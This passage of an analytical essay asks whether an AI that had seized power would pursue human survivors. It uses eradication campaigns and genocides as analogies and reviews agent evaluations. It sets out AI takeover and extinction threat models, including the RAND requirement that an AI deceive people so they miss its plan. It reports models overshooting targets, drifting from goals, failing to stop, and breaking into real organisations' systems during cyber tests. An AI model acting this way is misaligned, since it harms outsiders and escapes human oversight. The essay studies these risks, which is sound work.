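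The third type survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where cases have recently risen. *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (Xinhua, 2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by 23 October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025. Afghan health officials attribute the increase to refugees returning from Pakistan. Pakistan had confirmed 11 cases by 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026), bringing the total for the two countries to at least 53.

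The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), which runs the campaign, is still trying to eradicate polio. GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) records a budget of $786 million for 2026, or about $15 million for each reported case of wild polio. Much of that money goes on vaccinating children elsewhere and on outbreaks that began with the vaccine virus, so $15 million is not the cost of finding one infection.

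Smallpox was eradicated even though it was once far more common than polio is now. Eradication depended more on how easily searchers could find each remaining infection than on how many there were.

### The moa

Hunters can also wipe out a species without trying to. Moa, several species of large flightless birds that lived only in New Zealand, disappeared within 100 to 300 years of people arriving, according to the University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025). The Polynesian settlers wanted meat and eggs, and would presumably have been better off if the birds had survived.

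Holdaway, Allentoft and colleagues, in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, estimate that no more than 2,000 people lived in New Zealand before moa vanished from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. The moa's disappearance took less than 150 years, and there was never more than about one person per 100 square kilometres.

Moa were easy victims because they lived long, produced few young and had no experience of a predator as efficient as humans, according to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*. Hunters can wipe out a slow-breeding species without killing many each year. Suppose a population could grow by 5% a year but loses 8% to hunting. It shrinks by 3% a year, which might be hard to notice, but after 150 years only about 1% is left.

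For this to continue, people had to keep killing the same share of moa as the birds became rare. In the simple harvesting model, they would have stopped when moa were no longer worth the trouble of finding. But the settlers also ate fish, seals and other birds, so a shortage of moa would not have starved them. People looking for other food could still take a moa or its eggs, just as trawlers catch rare fish along with common ones.

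Holdaway and colleagues blame habitat destruction as well as hunting for the moa's extinction, but the sources agree that people were responsible. ScienceNordic reports that Allentoft found no genetic sign that moa were declining before people came, which counts against volcanoes, climate change and earlier disease as explanations. In the University of Adelaide's model, moa and people could have coexisted only if more than half of New Zealand's land had been off limits to hunters.

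The giant tortoises of Pinta met a similar end. They once numbered in the thousands, but whalers and other sailors took them for meat, and scientific collectors took some of the rest. The team that found the stray goat in 2003 also found the remains of fifteen tortoises, but no live ones. A death fraction of 100%, whether for a whole species or for its population on one island, therefore doesn't require an agent that intends to kill every member.

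### Animals that could not resist, and campaigns nobody started

The extermination of goats and moa is weak evidence about what would happen to prey that can plan. The hunters on Santiago had helicopters and semi-automatic rifles, and the goats could not threaten them or leave the island. A goat could learn to fear helicopters, but it could not work out what a radio collar was for and warn the others, so the same trick kept working. People could recognise such a trick and warn one another. They could also fight back, destroy the searchers' equipment or bargain to be left alone.

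The campaigns with good records are also a favourable sample. Planners of the Isabela campaign postponed the southern part of the island because it had a town and a mix of introduced species. Campbell and colleagues mention that an attempt to remove rats from Pinzón Island failed because managers doubted it would work and restricted its funding. Many other proposed campaigns probably never got a budget, so they left no costs to analyse. *Feral goat eradications on islands* lists lack of political will, unsuitable methods and failure to detect the last animals as main causes of failure in campaigns that did start.

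Failure seems to be much more common on the mainland. *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* concludes that, for most pest species, eradication from a whole region is unlikely to be feasible or worth the cost, and recommends continuing control. It quotes the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who wrote in 1977 that most attempts to eliminate populations had become "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting", meaning that hunters killed animals year after year and the survivors bred to replace them. The moa, which were hunted to extinction, are a selected example, since people have hunted many other species for thousands of years without wiping them out.

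The organised resistance to goat eradication in the Galápagos came from people. Carrion and colleagues count at least twelve deliberate releases of goats onto islands there since 1990. Some fishermen wanted a supply of meat, while others were putting pressure on the national park, which controls fishing permits. Protesters in 2004 displayed a sign threatening to release goats on Fernandina, the only large island that had never had introduced grazing animals. In 2009, three years after the park had declared Santiago free of goats, six were living there again. Monitoring the island and removing them cost $32,393.

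## Genocides and the pursuit of people in hiding

People in hiding can resist pursuit in ways that goats could not. Twentieth-century governments that set out to destroy a whole people still pursued those who hid, and historians have reconstructed the extent of the killing.

Nazi Germany and its allies and collaborators murdered about six million Jews. This was less than 0.3% of the world's population but two out of every three Jews in Europe, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Losses during the Holocaust*. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists and the people who joined them murdered most of the country's Tutsi, about 0.01% of the world's population. Steinhardt's list of catastrophes starts at 0.1% of the world's population, so Rwanda would be missing even if he had included genocides. When killing is intentional, the share of the world's population killed mainly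 reflects the size of the targeted group, not the share of that group killed.

### Shares of the targeted group

Historians can estimate Jewish losses by subtracting the people who survived or left a country from its pre-war Jewish population. Where records of deportations, camps and shootings exist, they can add up the deaths instead. Deportation records from much of western Europe are very reliable. Losses in Poland and the Soviet Union are harder to estimate because borders moved and many refugees crossed them. *Estimated Jewish Losses In The Holocaust*, from Israel's Holocaust memorial, Yad Vashem, also mentions smaller problems, such as some survivors in Poland registering in several towns while they looked for relatives. Yad Vashem puts the remaining error at no more than a few percent.

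These ranges cover the estimates of both institutions:

| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Death fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.3–3.35 million | 2.77–3 million | 83–91% |
| Latvia | 91,500–93,500 | 70,000–71,500 | 75–78% |
| Netherlands | about 140,000 | 100,000–102,000 | 71–73% |
| France | 300,000–350,000 | 73,000–77,000 | 22–25% |
| Denmark | 7,500–7,800 | 52–116 | about 1% |

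The starting date can change these shares a great deal. Yad Vashem starts with the 566,000 Jews who lived in Germany in 1933 and puts the share who died at about a quarter. USHMM starts with the 238,000 who were left in 1939 and puts it at 69%. Most of the difference comes from people who emigrated in between, some of whom the Germans later caught in other countries.

The shares also depend on how many people got away before the killers arrived. About 70,000 Latvian Jews were still in Latvia when the Germans took control, and the Germans and their collaborators killed about 98% of them. In the parts of the Soviet Union that Germany later occupied, about a million of the 2.1 million Jews fled or joined the army, and the killers murdered virtually all the others. The figures for these countries as a whole are lower because they include the people who escaped. But in France, about three-quarters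 of the Jews survived the occupation.

Researchers estimate how many Tutsi were killed in Rwanda by subtracting the survivors from the estimated Tutsi population in April 1994. The 1991 census recorded 597,459 Tutsi, or 8.4% of Rwandans, but discrimination gave Tutsi reason to register as Hutu. *Contested Counting* (McDoom, 2020) compared the census with local registers in one prefecture, where local officials knew the families and would have been hard to deceive. The total populations matched to within 1%, but the census had about 14% fewer Tutsi. *How Many Died in Rwanda?* (Verpoorten, 2020) found the same kind of gap across the country, ranging from 5% to 56%. In national totals from the local registers, Tutsi were nearly 11% of the population.

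The number of survivors is just as uncertain. The lowest common estimate, 150,000, combines a count in refugee camps with rough guesses about people elsewhere. A survivor census in 2006 found 309,000, but it included some Hutu widows and widowers of Tutsi, and Verpoorten suspects that financial support for survivors may have inflated it. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers* used a pre-genocide population extrapolated from the 1991 census. The three estimates compare as follows:

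| Estimate | Tutsi before the genocide | Survivors | Killed | Death fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | 657,000 | 150,000 | 507,000 | 77% |
| McDoom | 800,000 | 278,000–309,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 61–65% |
| Verpoorten | 812,000 | 150,000–250,000 | 562,000–662,000 | 69–82% |

Human Rights Watch and McDoom estimate nearly the same death toll but quite different fractions of the population killed, because McDoom's estimates of the original population and the number of survivors are both higher by about the same amount.

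The Rwandan government counts just over a million Tutsi dead. McDoom rejects this count because it would mean Tutsi made up nearly 18% of the population, a larger share than before the mass flight of Tutsi around 1960. A 2014 BBC documentary publicised a much lower figure of 200,000, which depends on a Tutsi population well below even the census count. The 38 signatories of an open letter called that figure "absurd", and the Rwanda scholar Filip Reyntjens wrote that it "flirts with genocide minimisation or denial" (both quoted in Verpoorten's *Rwanda*, 2014).

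### Pursuit after most of the victims were dead

Lewi Stone analysed records of the trains that carried Jews to three death camps in occupied Poland. In The Conversation, he estimates that the Germans murdered about 1.5 million Jews in 100 days in 1942, including people they shot elsewhere. By December the deportations had slowed markedly because, according to Stone's paper as quoted in Valley News, there were "very few Jews left to murder" in occupied Poland. Deaths per day also fall in an epidemic that nobody survives, as fewer people remain to be killed, and the slowdown did not mean that the remaining Jews were safe.

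Killing also continued long after the main deportations from the Netherlands. Tammes (2022) calculates in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide* that 36% of Jewish women and 43% of Jewish men from the Netherlands were still alive in September 1943, and 28% of both by the end of the war. About a fifth of those women and a third of those men therefore died before the war ended. Some of them were already in camps in September 1943, so these deaths are a poor measure of how thoroughly the Germans searched for people in hiding.

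The historian Jan Grabowski's *Hunt for the Jews* provides more direct evidence from Dąbrowa Tarnowska, a rural county in south-eastern Poland. In 1931 the county had 66,678 inhabitants, including 4,807 Jews. In 1942 the Germans emptied the ghettos and deported most of the county's remaining Jews to the Belzec death camp. Grabowski used survivors' testimonies, post-war Polish trials and later West German investigations to trace 337 Jews who then tried to hide in the county. Of these, 51 survived, which is 15% of the people he traced and about 1% of the county's 1931 Jewish population.

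The *Maclean's* article "New research reveals some Poles were encouraged by the Nazis" reports how the other 286 died, as far as Grabowski could establish. Germans acting alone found and killed seven. Local people, or the Polish "blue" police who served under the Germans, denounced or killed 220. The remaining 59 deaths fall into neither group.

Grabowski cautions that many others died without leaving any record, so the survival rate may have been lower than 15%. He may also have missed survivors. Gontarczyk (2023), in *Jan Grabowski's Judenjagd*, a hostile review by a historian at Poland's state Institute of National Remembrance, cites records of at least twice as many survivors. With 102 survivors and no additional deaths, 74% of those in hiding would have died instead of 85%. Gontarczyk also objects that Grabowski relied on trials of Poles accused of betraying Jews and passed over many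 files on killings by Germans. If so, the ratio of 220 to seven may overstate the local share of the killing, but most people in hiding would still have died. Grabowski has since given a similar survival rate for a much larger group, telling The Forward that about 250,000 Jews fled to the villages and forests of eastern Poland and that about 35,000 of them, or 14%, survived.

Grabowski's *Rural Society and the Jews in Hiding* describes how the Germans used village institutions to find people. Night watchmen stopped strangers, and volunteer firefighters searched farms. The penalty for sheltering Jews was death, and village elders could also face death if Jews were hiding in their area. The police appointed "hostages", residents whom they would punish if their neighbours did not join a hunt. In some places captors received 500 zlotys and a kilogram of sugar for each Jew, along with the victim's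 clothes.

The hunters put great effort into catching very few people. In March 1943 about 300 people, nearly all the adults in one village, turned out to catch a mother, her three sons and another man. They beat all five and handed them over to the German police to be shot. In the spring of 1944, firefighters in a village outside the county searched several times and found nobody. In June they searched a farm and found a couple and four children.

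In the simple search model, an agent stops when finding the next target takes more effort than it is worth. Here the villagers did much of the searching, so the Germans had little extra work to do even as each person took more effort to find. Some peasants resented losing a day's work to a hunt that found no one, and one testified that he had spent two hours hiding in the bushes while others searched. The hunts still continued until the end of the German occupation, more than two years after the ghettos were gone.

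### What stopped the killers

Both genocides ended in military defeat. The Germans controlled Dąbrowa Tarnowska until January 1945, when Soviet forces arrived. In Rwanda, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, drove out the government responsible for the genocide and set up a new one on 19 July 1994. There is little sign in either case that the killers would otherwise have stopped while they could still find victims.

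Before those defeats, many people survived because they escaped or because a state refused to deport them. In Denmark, 7,220 Jews reached neutral Sweden, most of them in boats crewed by Danes. Bulgaria deported virtually all of the more than 11,000 Jews in the parts of Yugoslavia and Greece that it had annexed. It was evidently able to deport the roughly 50,000 in Bulgaria proper too, but chose not to after politicians and church leaders there protested.

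Ordinary people helped both the killers and those in hiding. The historian Omer Bartov, quoted by Grabowski, argues that the Germans would have killed far fewer Jews without so many willing collaborators, and that hardly any of those in hiding would have lived without neighbours who gave them food or shelter. Grabowski concludes that the hunts were so effective partly because of the participants' zeal, and not only because they feared German reprisals. The killing in Rwanda also depended on wide participation, by many ordinary Hutu as well as soldiers, police and militias.

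Military defeat and escape across a border could also limit killing by an AI, because neither depends on the killer being human. But both require an army or a place that the killer does not control. After a takeover in which AI systems seized effectively all power, there might be no country like Sweden to escape to and no army left to defeat them. Some people could still hide in remote places, but no outside force would stop the AI systems from searching for them.

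Refusal to take part is a less dependable restraint on an AI than on a government. A government needs officials, police and drivers, any of whom may refuse, but an AI that controlled enough machines could do without them. Other AI systems might refuse to help, though copies of a single system would probably all refuse or all comply. An AI that still needed people would be easier to obstruct. But in Dąbrowa Tarnowska the Germans got a great deal of help with threats, small rewards and the promise of other people's belongings, and an AI could offer much the same.

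Some of the motives were also human. Grabowski describes greed for "Jewish gold", hostility to Jews and fear of what the neighbours might do. An AI might not have any of these motives, and would then need another reason to pursue people. The hunts also relied on informers who were not targets. If an AI were pursuing everyone, people would have less to gain by betraying one another, but anyone who offered food or shelter would be a target too.

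### Cases chosen for their intent

Tammes defines genocide by the intent to destroy a population group in whole or in part. A list of genocides therefore includes only cases in which the killers had that intent. It leaves out conquerors who did not, so it would overstate how likely conquerors in general are to attempt genocide.

During their occupation of Poland, the Germans murdered a far larger share of Jews than of non-Jewish Poles. USHMM's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* estimates that they murdered about 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles. That was about 6% of a population of more than 30 million, compared with 83–91% of Poland's Jews. The Germans could have killed more non-Jewish Poles. They also wanted Polish grain and labour, and Grabowski describes the quotas for both that they imposed on the villages.

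Most conquerors have left most of the conquered alive, often because living subjects could work and pay taxes. Even an AI that wanted to rule might not need to kill many people to take over. A forecaster therefore has to estimate separately how likely an AI is to want a whole population dead and how many people would die if it did. Genocides are evidence about the second question. The wider history of conquest bears more on the first, but it is reassuring only if people would be as useful to an AI as the conquered were to their conquerors, or if the AI had some other reason to let them live.

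## Whether an AI would pursue survivors

No AI system has yet been in a position to pursue a human population, so forecasters have to rely on tests of much more limited behaviour and on arguments about future systems. The tests are most useful for judging persistence. An agent that stops once it has enough might leave survivors alone, but one that carries on out of habit could be dangerous even if it gained nothing by killing them.

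### Agents that do not stop at enough

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity at a target instead of increasing it indefinitely. In the simplest task, the model decides at each step how much an imaginary body should eat. Eating raises the body's reserves, and random changes push them up or down. The model earns a point for every unit eaten, but once the reserves are more than 10 units from the target, it loses ten points for each unit of the difference. Two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, each completed ten trials of 100 steps, and both mostly kept the reserves close to the target.

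Both models did much worse with two separate levels to manage, repeatedly driving one far above its target while the other stayed near its own. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for 41 steps and then began to overshoot. In another, it ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. By then it was eating up to 325 units in a step, which earned 325 points but brought a penalty of about 110,000.

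The models kept eating as if they could never have enough, although an agent maximising its points would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, or may fall back on "more is better" when a task becomes confusing. If so, an agent could keep acting long after its actions had stopped serving any goal, and the stopping rules from search theory would not apply to it.

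The same experiments give little support for a general tendency to take too much. When the models harvested a resource that regrows, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, but GPT-4o mini took less than it safely could. The researchers published selected failures without saying how often they occurred. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language-model agents gathering apples from shared trees also tended to exhaust the trees by the end of the simulation. Human groups kept the trees going through longer runs in which the apples grew back more slowly. However, a group can exhaust a shared resource even if none of its members is insatiable, because one member may take what another leaves.

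*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) provides more recent evidence about whether agents notice that further effort is pointless. It covers 19,371 attempts at software repairs by eight configurations of leading models. The researchers had placed obstacles in the tasks that called for the agent to stop and ask for help. The agents usually gathered enough evidence to see that they should stop, but kept going. A simple monitor that prompted them to review the remaining work raised one measure of success from 7.6% to 21.8%.

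*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a similar failure, mainly in small models. Agents kept consulting a source they could recognise as useless. When the researchers told them they could take 16 actions instead of eight, they answered at the sixteenth instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many useless queries and succeeded no more often.

A sensible searcher stops once it is unlikely enough that anyone is left to find. The agents in these studies would be bad at judging when to stop, and would tend to search until their time ran out. The deadline did stop them, but a person had set it, and an AI that had taken over would set its own.

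### Holding on to a goal

Hunting down scattered survivors could take years, so an AI that easily lost track of its goal would be bad at it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how well four models from 2024 kept to a goal while managing an imaginary investment fund. For example, a model might be told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while news articles and emails from colleagues pressed it to pursue profit. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget the model put into shares that suited its goal than it did without the pressure.

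Every model drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models emphatically to ignore everything else removed most of the drift.

In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 steps. Across the four models, failing to sell the old shares was a bigger problem than buying more of the wrong ones. Arike and colleagues think the models were mostly copying their earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this explanation are not statistically significant.

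Newer models drift less from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released up to late 2025. All of them except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps under pressure. But many drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, and only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently.

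Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through some runs by rewriting the model's instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new one.

So it would be unwise to count on an AI forgetting its goal. The lapses are only partly reassuring. An AI that killed people to secure a takeover should have no reason to continue once it was safe, but several of these models kept acting on a temporary or cancelled goal after its purpose had gone. The experiments were still very different from a campaign lasting years. The runs were short, the goals came from written instructions, and Arike and colleagues did not study goals that a model might acquire in training.

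### Breaking into real systems

The clearest examples of AI systems persisting at a harmful task outside a simulation are four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but the testing company had connected them by mistake, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

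The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were not. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident and added clues that the systems were real. The clues made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

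An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised it was on the real internet, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the test allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that the attack was unauthorised. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't.

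Anthropic then built a simulated test resembling the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real situations, since the later models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated.

Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

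An AI can persist at a task without having a motive to kill. The models harmed outsiders because the outsiders' systems looked like a way to get the answer, and the models would presumably have ignored those systems if the answer had been somewhere else. The incidents are therefore better evidence that an AI might accept harm to people as a side effect than that it would seek out people to harm.

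### Whether an AI could reach everyone

Michael Vermeer led a 2025 study at RAND, an American research institute, called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

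RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its conclusions. RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. It could not determine whether an AI-caused pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. It considered deliberate heating a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

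Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. Reducing 800,000 survivors to 4,000 would mean killing 199 of every 200. Many of the survivors would be in communities that had cut themselves off, as Fairbanks did in 1918. The RAND team concluded that an AI would have to take further action to reach these communities, so even a catastrophe that began as an epidemic would cause extinction only if the AI pursued the survivors.

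According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover the plan in time

An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and data centres would be a little like a pathogen. If it killed too many people, these would shut down, much as a pathogen runs out of hosts. Unlike a pathogen, the AI might anticipate this and wait until machines could do the work. Its dependence on people would then delay the killing without limiting the eventual death toll.

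Survivors might also die without anyone pursuing them. The RAND report warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived at first. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* is more optimistic, judging extinction fairly unlikely even if a catastrophe leaves only about 800,000 people. If the damage to the climate were temporary, survivors would have to manage without traditional farming for a decade at most, and radioactive fallout would probably not be widespread enough to kill them all. This assumes that the catastrophe ends, as an epidemic would, so it offers little reassurance if the cause is an agent that is still active.

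### Taking control first

Critics of the RAND study object that it considers killing and control in the wrong order. They argue that an AI might first take control with few deaths and then have as long as it liked to do anything else. They cite the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population.

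The comparison understates the toll of the conquest, because the bombing came after several days of fighting. The critics' stronger evidence is that over the following years the Germans murdered nearly three-quarters of the country's Jews, many times the number of people who had died in the invasion. The toll of a conquest is therefore a poor guide to how many people the conquerors will kill once nobody can resist them.

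An AI that already governed would avoid several of the obstacles that the RAND team identified. It would not need to hide its plans, and with no deadline, it could wait to look for isolated communities until searching took few resources.

An AI in control would also lose one of its main reasons for killing people, since a few villages would threaten it much less than organised opponents would. The critics' argument makes extinction look more achievable, but it does not make an AI more likely to want it. The critics seem to accept this, since they say only that an AI could cause extinction after a loss of control if it wished.

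An AI might prefer to kill survivors while they were weak if it thought they could one day recover and threaten it, or build a rival AI. Whether that was worth the trouble would depend on how easily it could watch or confine them instead.

### Why an AI might kill people or spare them

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many of the people alive at the time of a successful AI takeover would die as a result. He guesses about half in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction, which he defines as the death of every human within 300 years of the takeover. He counts changing someone into an extremely different person without their consent as a death. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

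The estimate is most useful for how it divides the risk among causes:

| Cause, given a takeover | Expected share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | about 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | about 25% | 5% |
| A wish to kill people or drastically alter them | not given | 4% |

Greenblatt's extinction figures add up to about 23%, which he rounds up. Only four percentage points come from an AI that actively wants people dead, and he puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8%. He thinks an AI could acquire such a wish because people feature so heavily in its training, but he expects most AI systems would, on reflection, care about something less specific.

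The deaths in the second row are mostly instrumental. An AI might kill people because this would make a takeover more likely to succeed or help it keep power afterwards. Failed attempts by other AI systems could add to the toll. Greenblatt expects more killing if the AI is relatively weak, because a very powerful one could take over without it. An AI might also have reasons to limit the deaths, such as keeping human allies while it still needed them.

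Industrial expansion is the largest cause. An AI that wanted as much energy and material as possible might build so many factories and power plants that the Earth became uninhabitable. Greenblatt mentions boiling oceans, so he seems to have in mind far more industry than exists today. He expects that everyone would die if the AI had all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive.

But he also thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually collect from space. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could justify that. The ways of satisfying it that take the fewest resources might be grim, such as keeping people in a shelter while the AI destroyed the world outside.

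Greenblatt gives two kinds of reason for such a preference. The AI might care slightly about people for their own sake, perhaps because of its training. Or it might expect a reward for sparing them, either from an alien civilisation it meets later or from a distant party it cannot communicate with. A reward from such a distant party would depend on acausal trade, a proposed kind of cooperation in which each side predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly. Many readers will find this far-fetched, and Greenblatt himself is not sure that an AI would care about it.

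He puts the chance of at least a weak preference at about 85%. There is then roughly a 20% chance that it would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and suffices is about 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. He gives three reasons why it might fail:

- The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay was too costly.
- Several AI systems might be racing one another and be unable to agree to slow down.
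- An AI might simply never get round to such a minor priority, as people and organisations often don't.

He thinks a stronger preference is about 30% likely, and it could overcome some of these problems. After accounting for that and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that industry would kill a large share of humanity.

The 85% is the figure most open to dispute. A commenter on the notes accepts the basic argument but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argues that it is difficult to train an AI to care about people in a way they would recognise, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. An AI that had learned a distorted version of this care might be content with crude simulations of people praising it. Replacing 85% with 10–15% in Greenblatt's calculation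 lowers the chance that a weak preference exists and suffices from 68% to 8–12%.

Better-known researchers disagree in a similar way. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that an AI could well care a little about people, since people make small sacrifices for weaker beings they have no need to help. That behaviour is some evidence about systems trained on what people write and do, but people have also driven many species extinct while caring slightly about animals.

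The small size of the sacrifice would save people only if the AI noticed that it could avoid the harm, weighed the tradeoff sensibly, and acted on it. The test results give some reason to doubt that it would. GPT-4o mini gave up about 110,000 points to gain 325, and Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack that it had strong reasons to think was doing real damage. More capable systems may be more sensible.

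### Few deaths or nearly all

Another forecaster, responding to Greenblatt, expects the outcome to be closer to all or nothing. The forecaster gives a 29% chance that a superintelligent AI either causes extinction or keeps only a tiny, powerless remnant of humanity alive, a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

These figures include futures without a takeover, so they are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's. If a takeover happens, the same forecaster expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

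Resistance is the main reason to expect few outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people through carelessness and leaves billions more undisturbed. People who saw an AI's industry making the planet uninhabitable would fight back. Either they would win early, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. On this view, the side effects of its industry could give an AI a new motive to pursue survivors.

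The argument that an AI would spare humans because keeping them alive takes few resources has a real gap. Sparing people who do nothing requires very little of the AI, but sparing people who are trying to destroy it might require a lot, and a weak preference would not justify that. Greenblatt grants that a very weak preference would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. The disagreement is largely about whether people could still resist once an AI had effectively all power. If they could not, the AI would have no more need to exterminate them than people have to exterminate wild animals that damage a fence.

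A second reason is that societies often cope with a threat until their defences fail, and then suffer far more. Hospitals keep deaths down until they have too many patients to treat, and an army can protect civilians until an enemy defeats it. But the collapse of care in Okak in 1918 did not kill everyone, and military defeat has usually left most of a conquered population alive. Failing defences therefore explain how a death toll could jump, but not why it would reach 100%.

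The forecaster also compares AI takeovers to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce an impact that only some passengers survive. By this analogy, an AI would need a fairly specific combination of power and intentions to kill about half of humanity.

The comparison with an aircraft crash seems weaker than the point about resistance. Everyone in a crashing aircraft faces roughly the same impact at the same moment, whereas people are spread across the world and an AI could harm them in different ways over many years. Large catastrophes have often killed a substantial part of a population but not nearly all of it, as the Black Death did in Europe. The Rwandan genocide also left survivors, but an army cut it short, so its toll is a poor guide to what would happen if no army were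 left.

Finally, an AI might pursue survivors because it was not acting rationally. A system that was confused or had taken on a malicious personality might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. The incidents at Anthropic make biased reasoning plausible, but they involved models that were too determined to complete an assigned task, which is quite different from suddenly wanting to kill. Irrationality could also help people survive if it led an AI to abandon the search or miss places where they were hiding.

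### Harm that does not depend on how many people are left

Heat from factories, which Greenblatt considers the largest cause of death, would kill differently from both an epidemic and a hunt. It would not run short of hosts as a pathogen does, and the AI would not have to spend extra resources on each death, as it would if it hunted people. The AI would not need to know where the last people were, or whether there were any.

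A simple calculation shows what this means. Suppose that an AI's activities kill a fixed share of the remaining people each year, and that births would otherwise increase the population by 2% a year. Starting from 8.2 billion people, the results are:

| Share killed each year | Yearly change in population | Time until fewer than one person is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1% | never |
| 3% | −1% | about 2,300 years |
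| 10% | −8% | about 270 years |
| 50% | −48% | about 35 years |

The decline would not stop by itself at any population size. It would continue as long as yearly losses exceeded the rate at which people could replace themselves, as with the moa. A severe side effect would therefore kill everyone even if the AI had never thought about people, but a mild one could last forever without causing extinction. Real survivors would probably die out sooner than in the table, because they would become too few and too scattered to have children, though they might last longer if they could shelter from the damage.

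Other side effects would limit themselves, much as an epidemic does. If an AI took nine-tenths of the world's farmland, many people would starve, but the remaining tenth could still feed some people, and each survivor would have a better chance of eating as others died. That protection would last only while the AI left the remaining land alone. If it kept expanding, the land could support fewer and fewer people.

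Changes to the temperature or the air are more dangerous because they don't ease as people die. They could still spare some people if the damage was uneven. For example, pollution around factories would leave distant islands habitable, at least until factories were built there too.

Vermeer writes that none of his RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, while Greenblatt thinks accidental extinction is the most likely kind. Both could be right, because they consider different situations. The RAND team considered threats that an AI might create in a world that people still largely ran, where causing extinction would take deliberate effort and concealment. Greenblatt considers what might happen after a takeover, when industry could grow far beyond its present size and nobody could stop it.

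Keeping fewer people alive would take fewer resources, so an AI that would not slow its expansion for eight billion people might still build a shelter for ten thousand. More than 99.99% of the world's population would then have died, but humanity would not be extinct. The survivors would depend entirely on the AI continuing to consider them worth the resources.

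## How forecasters can use the historical maximum

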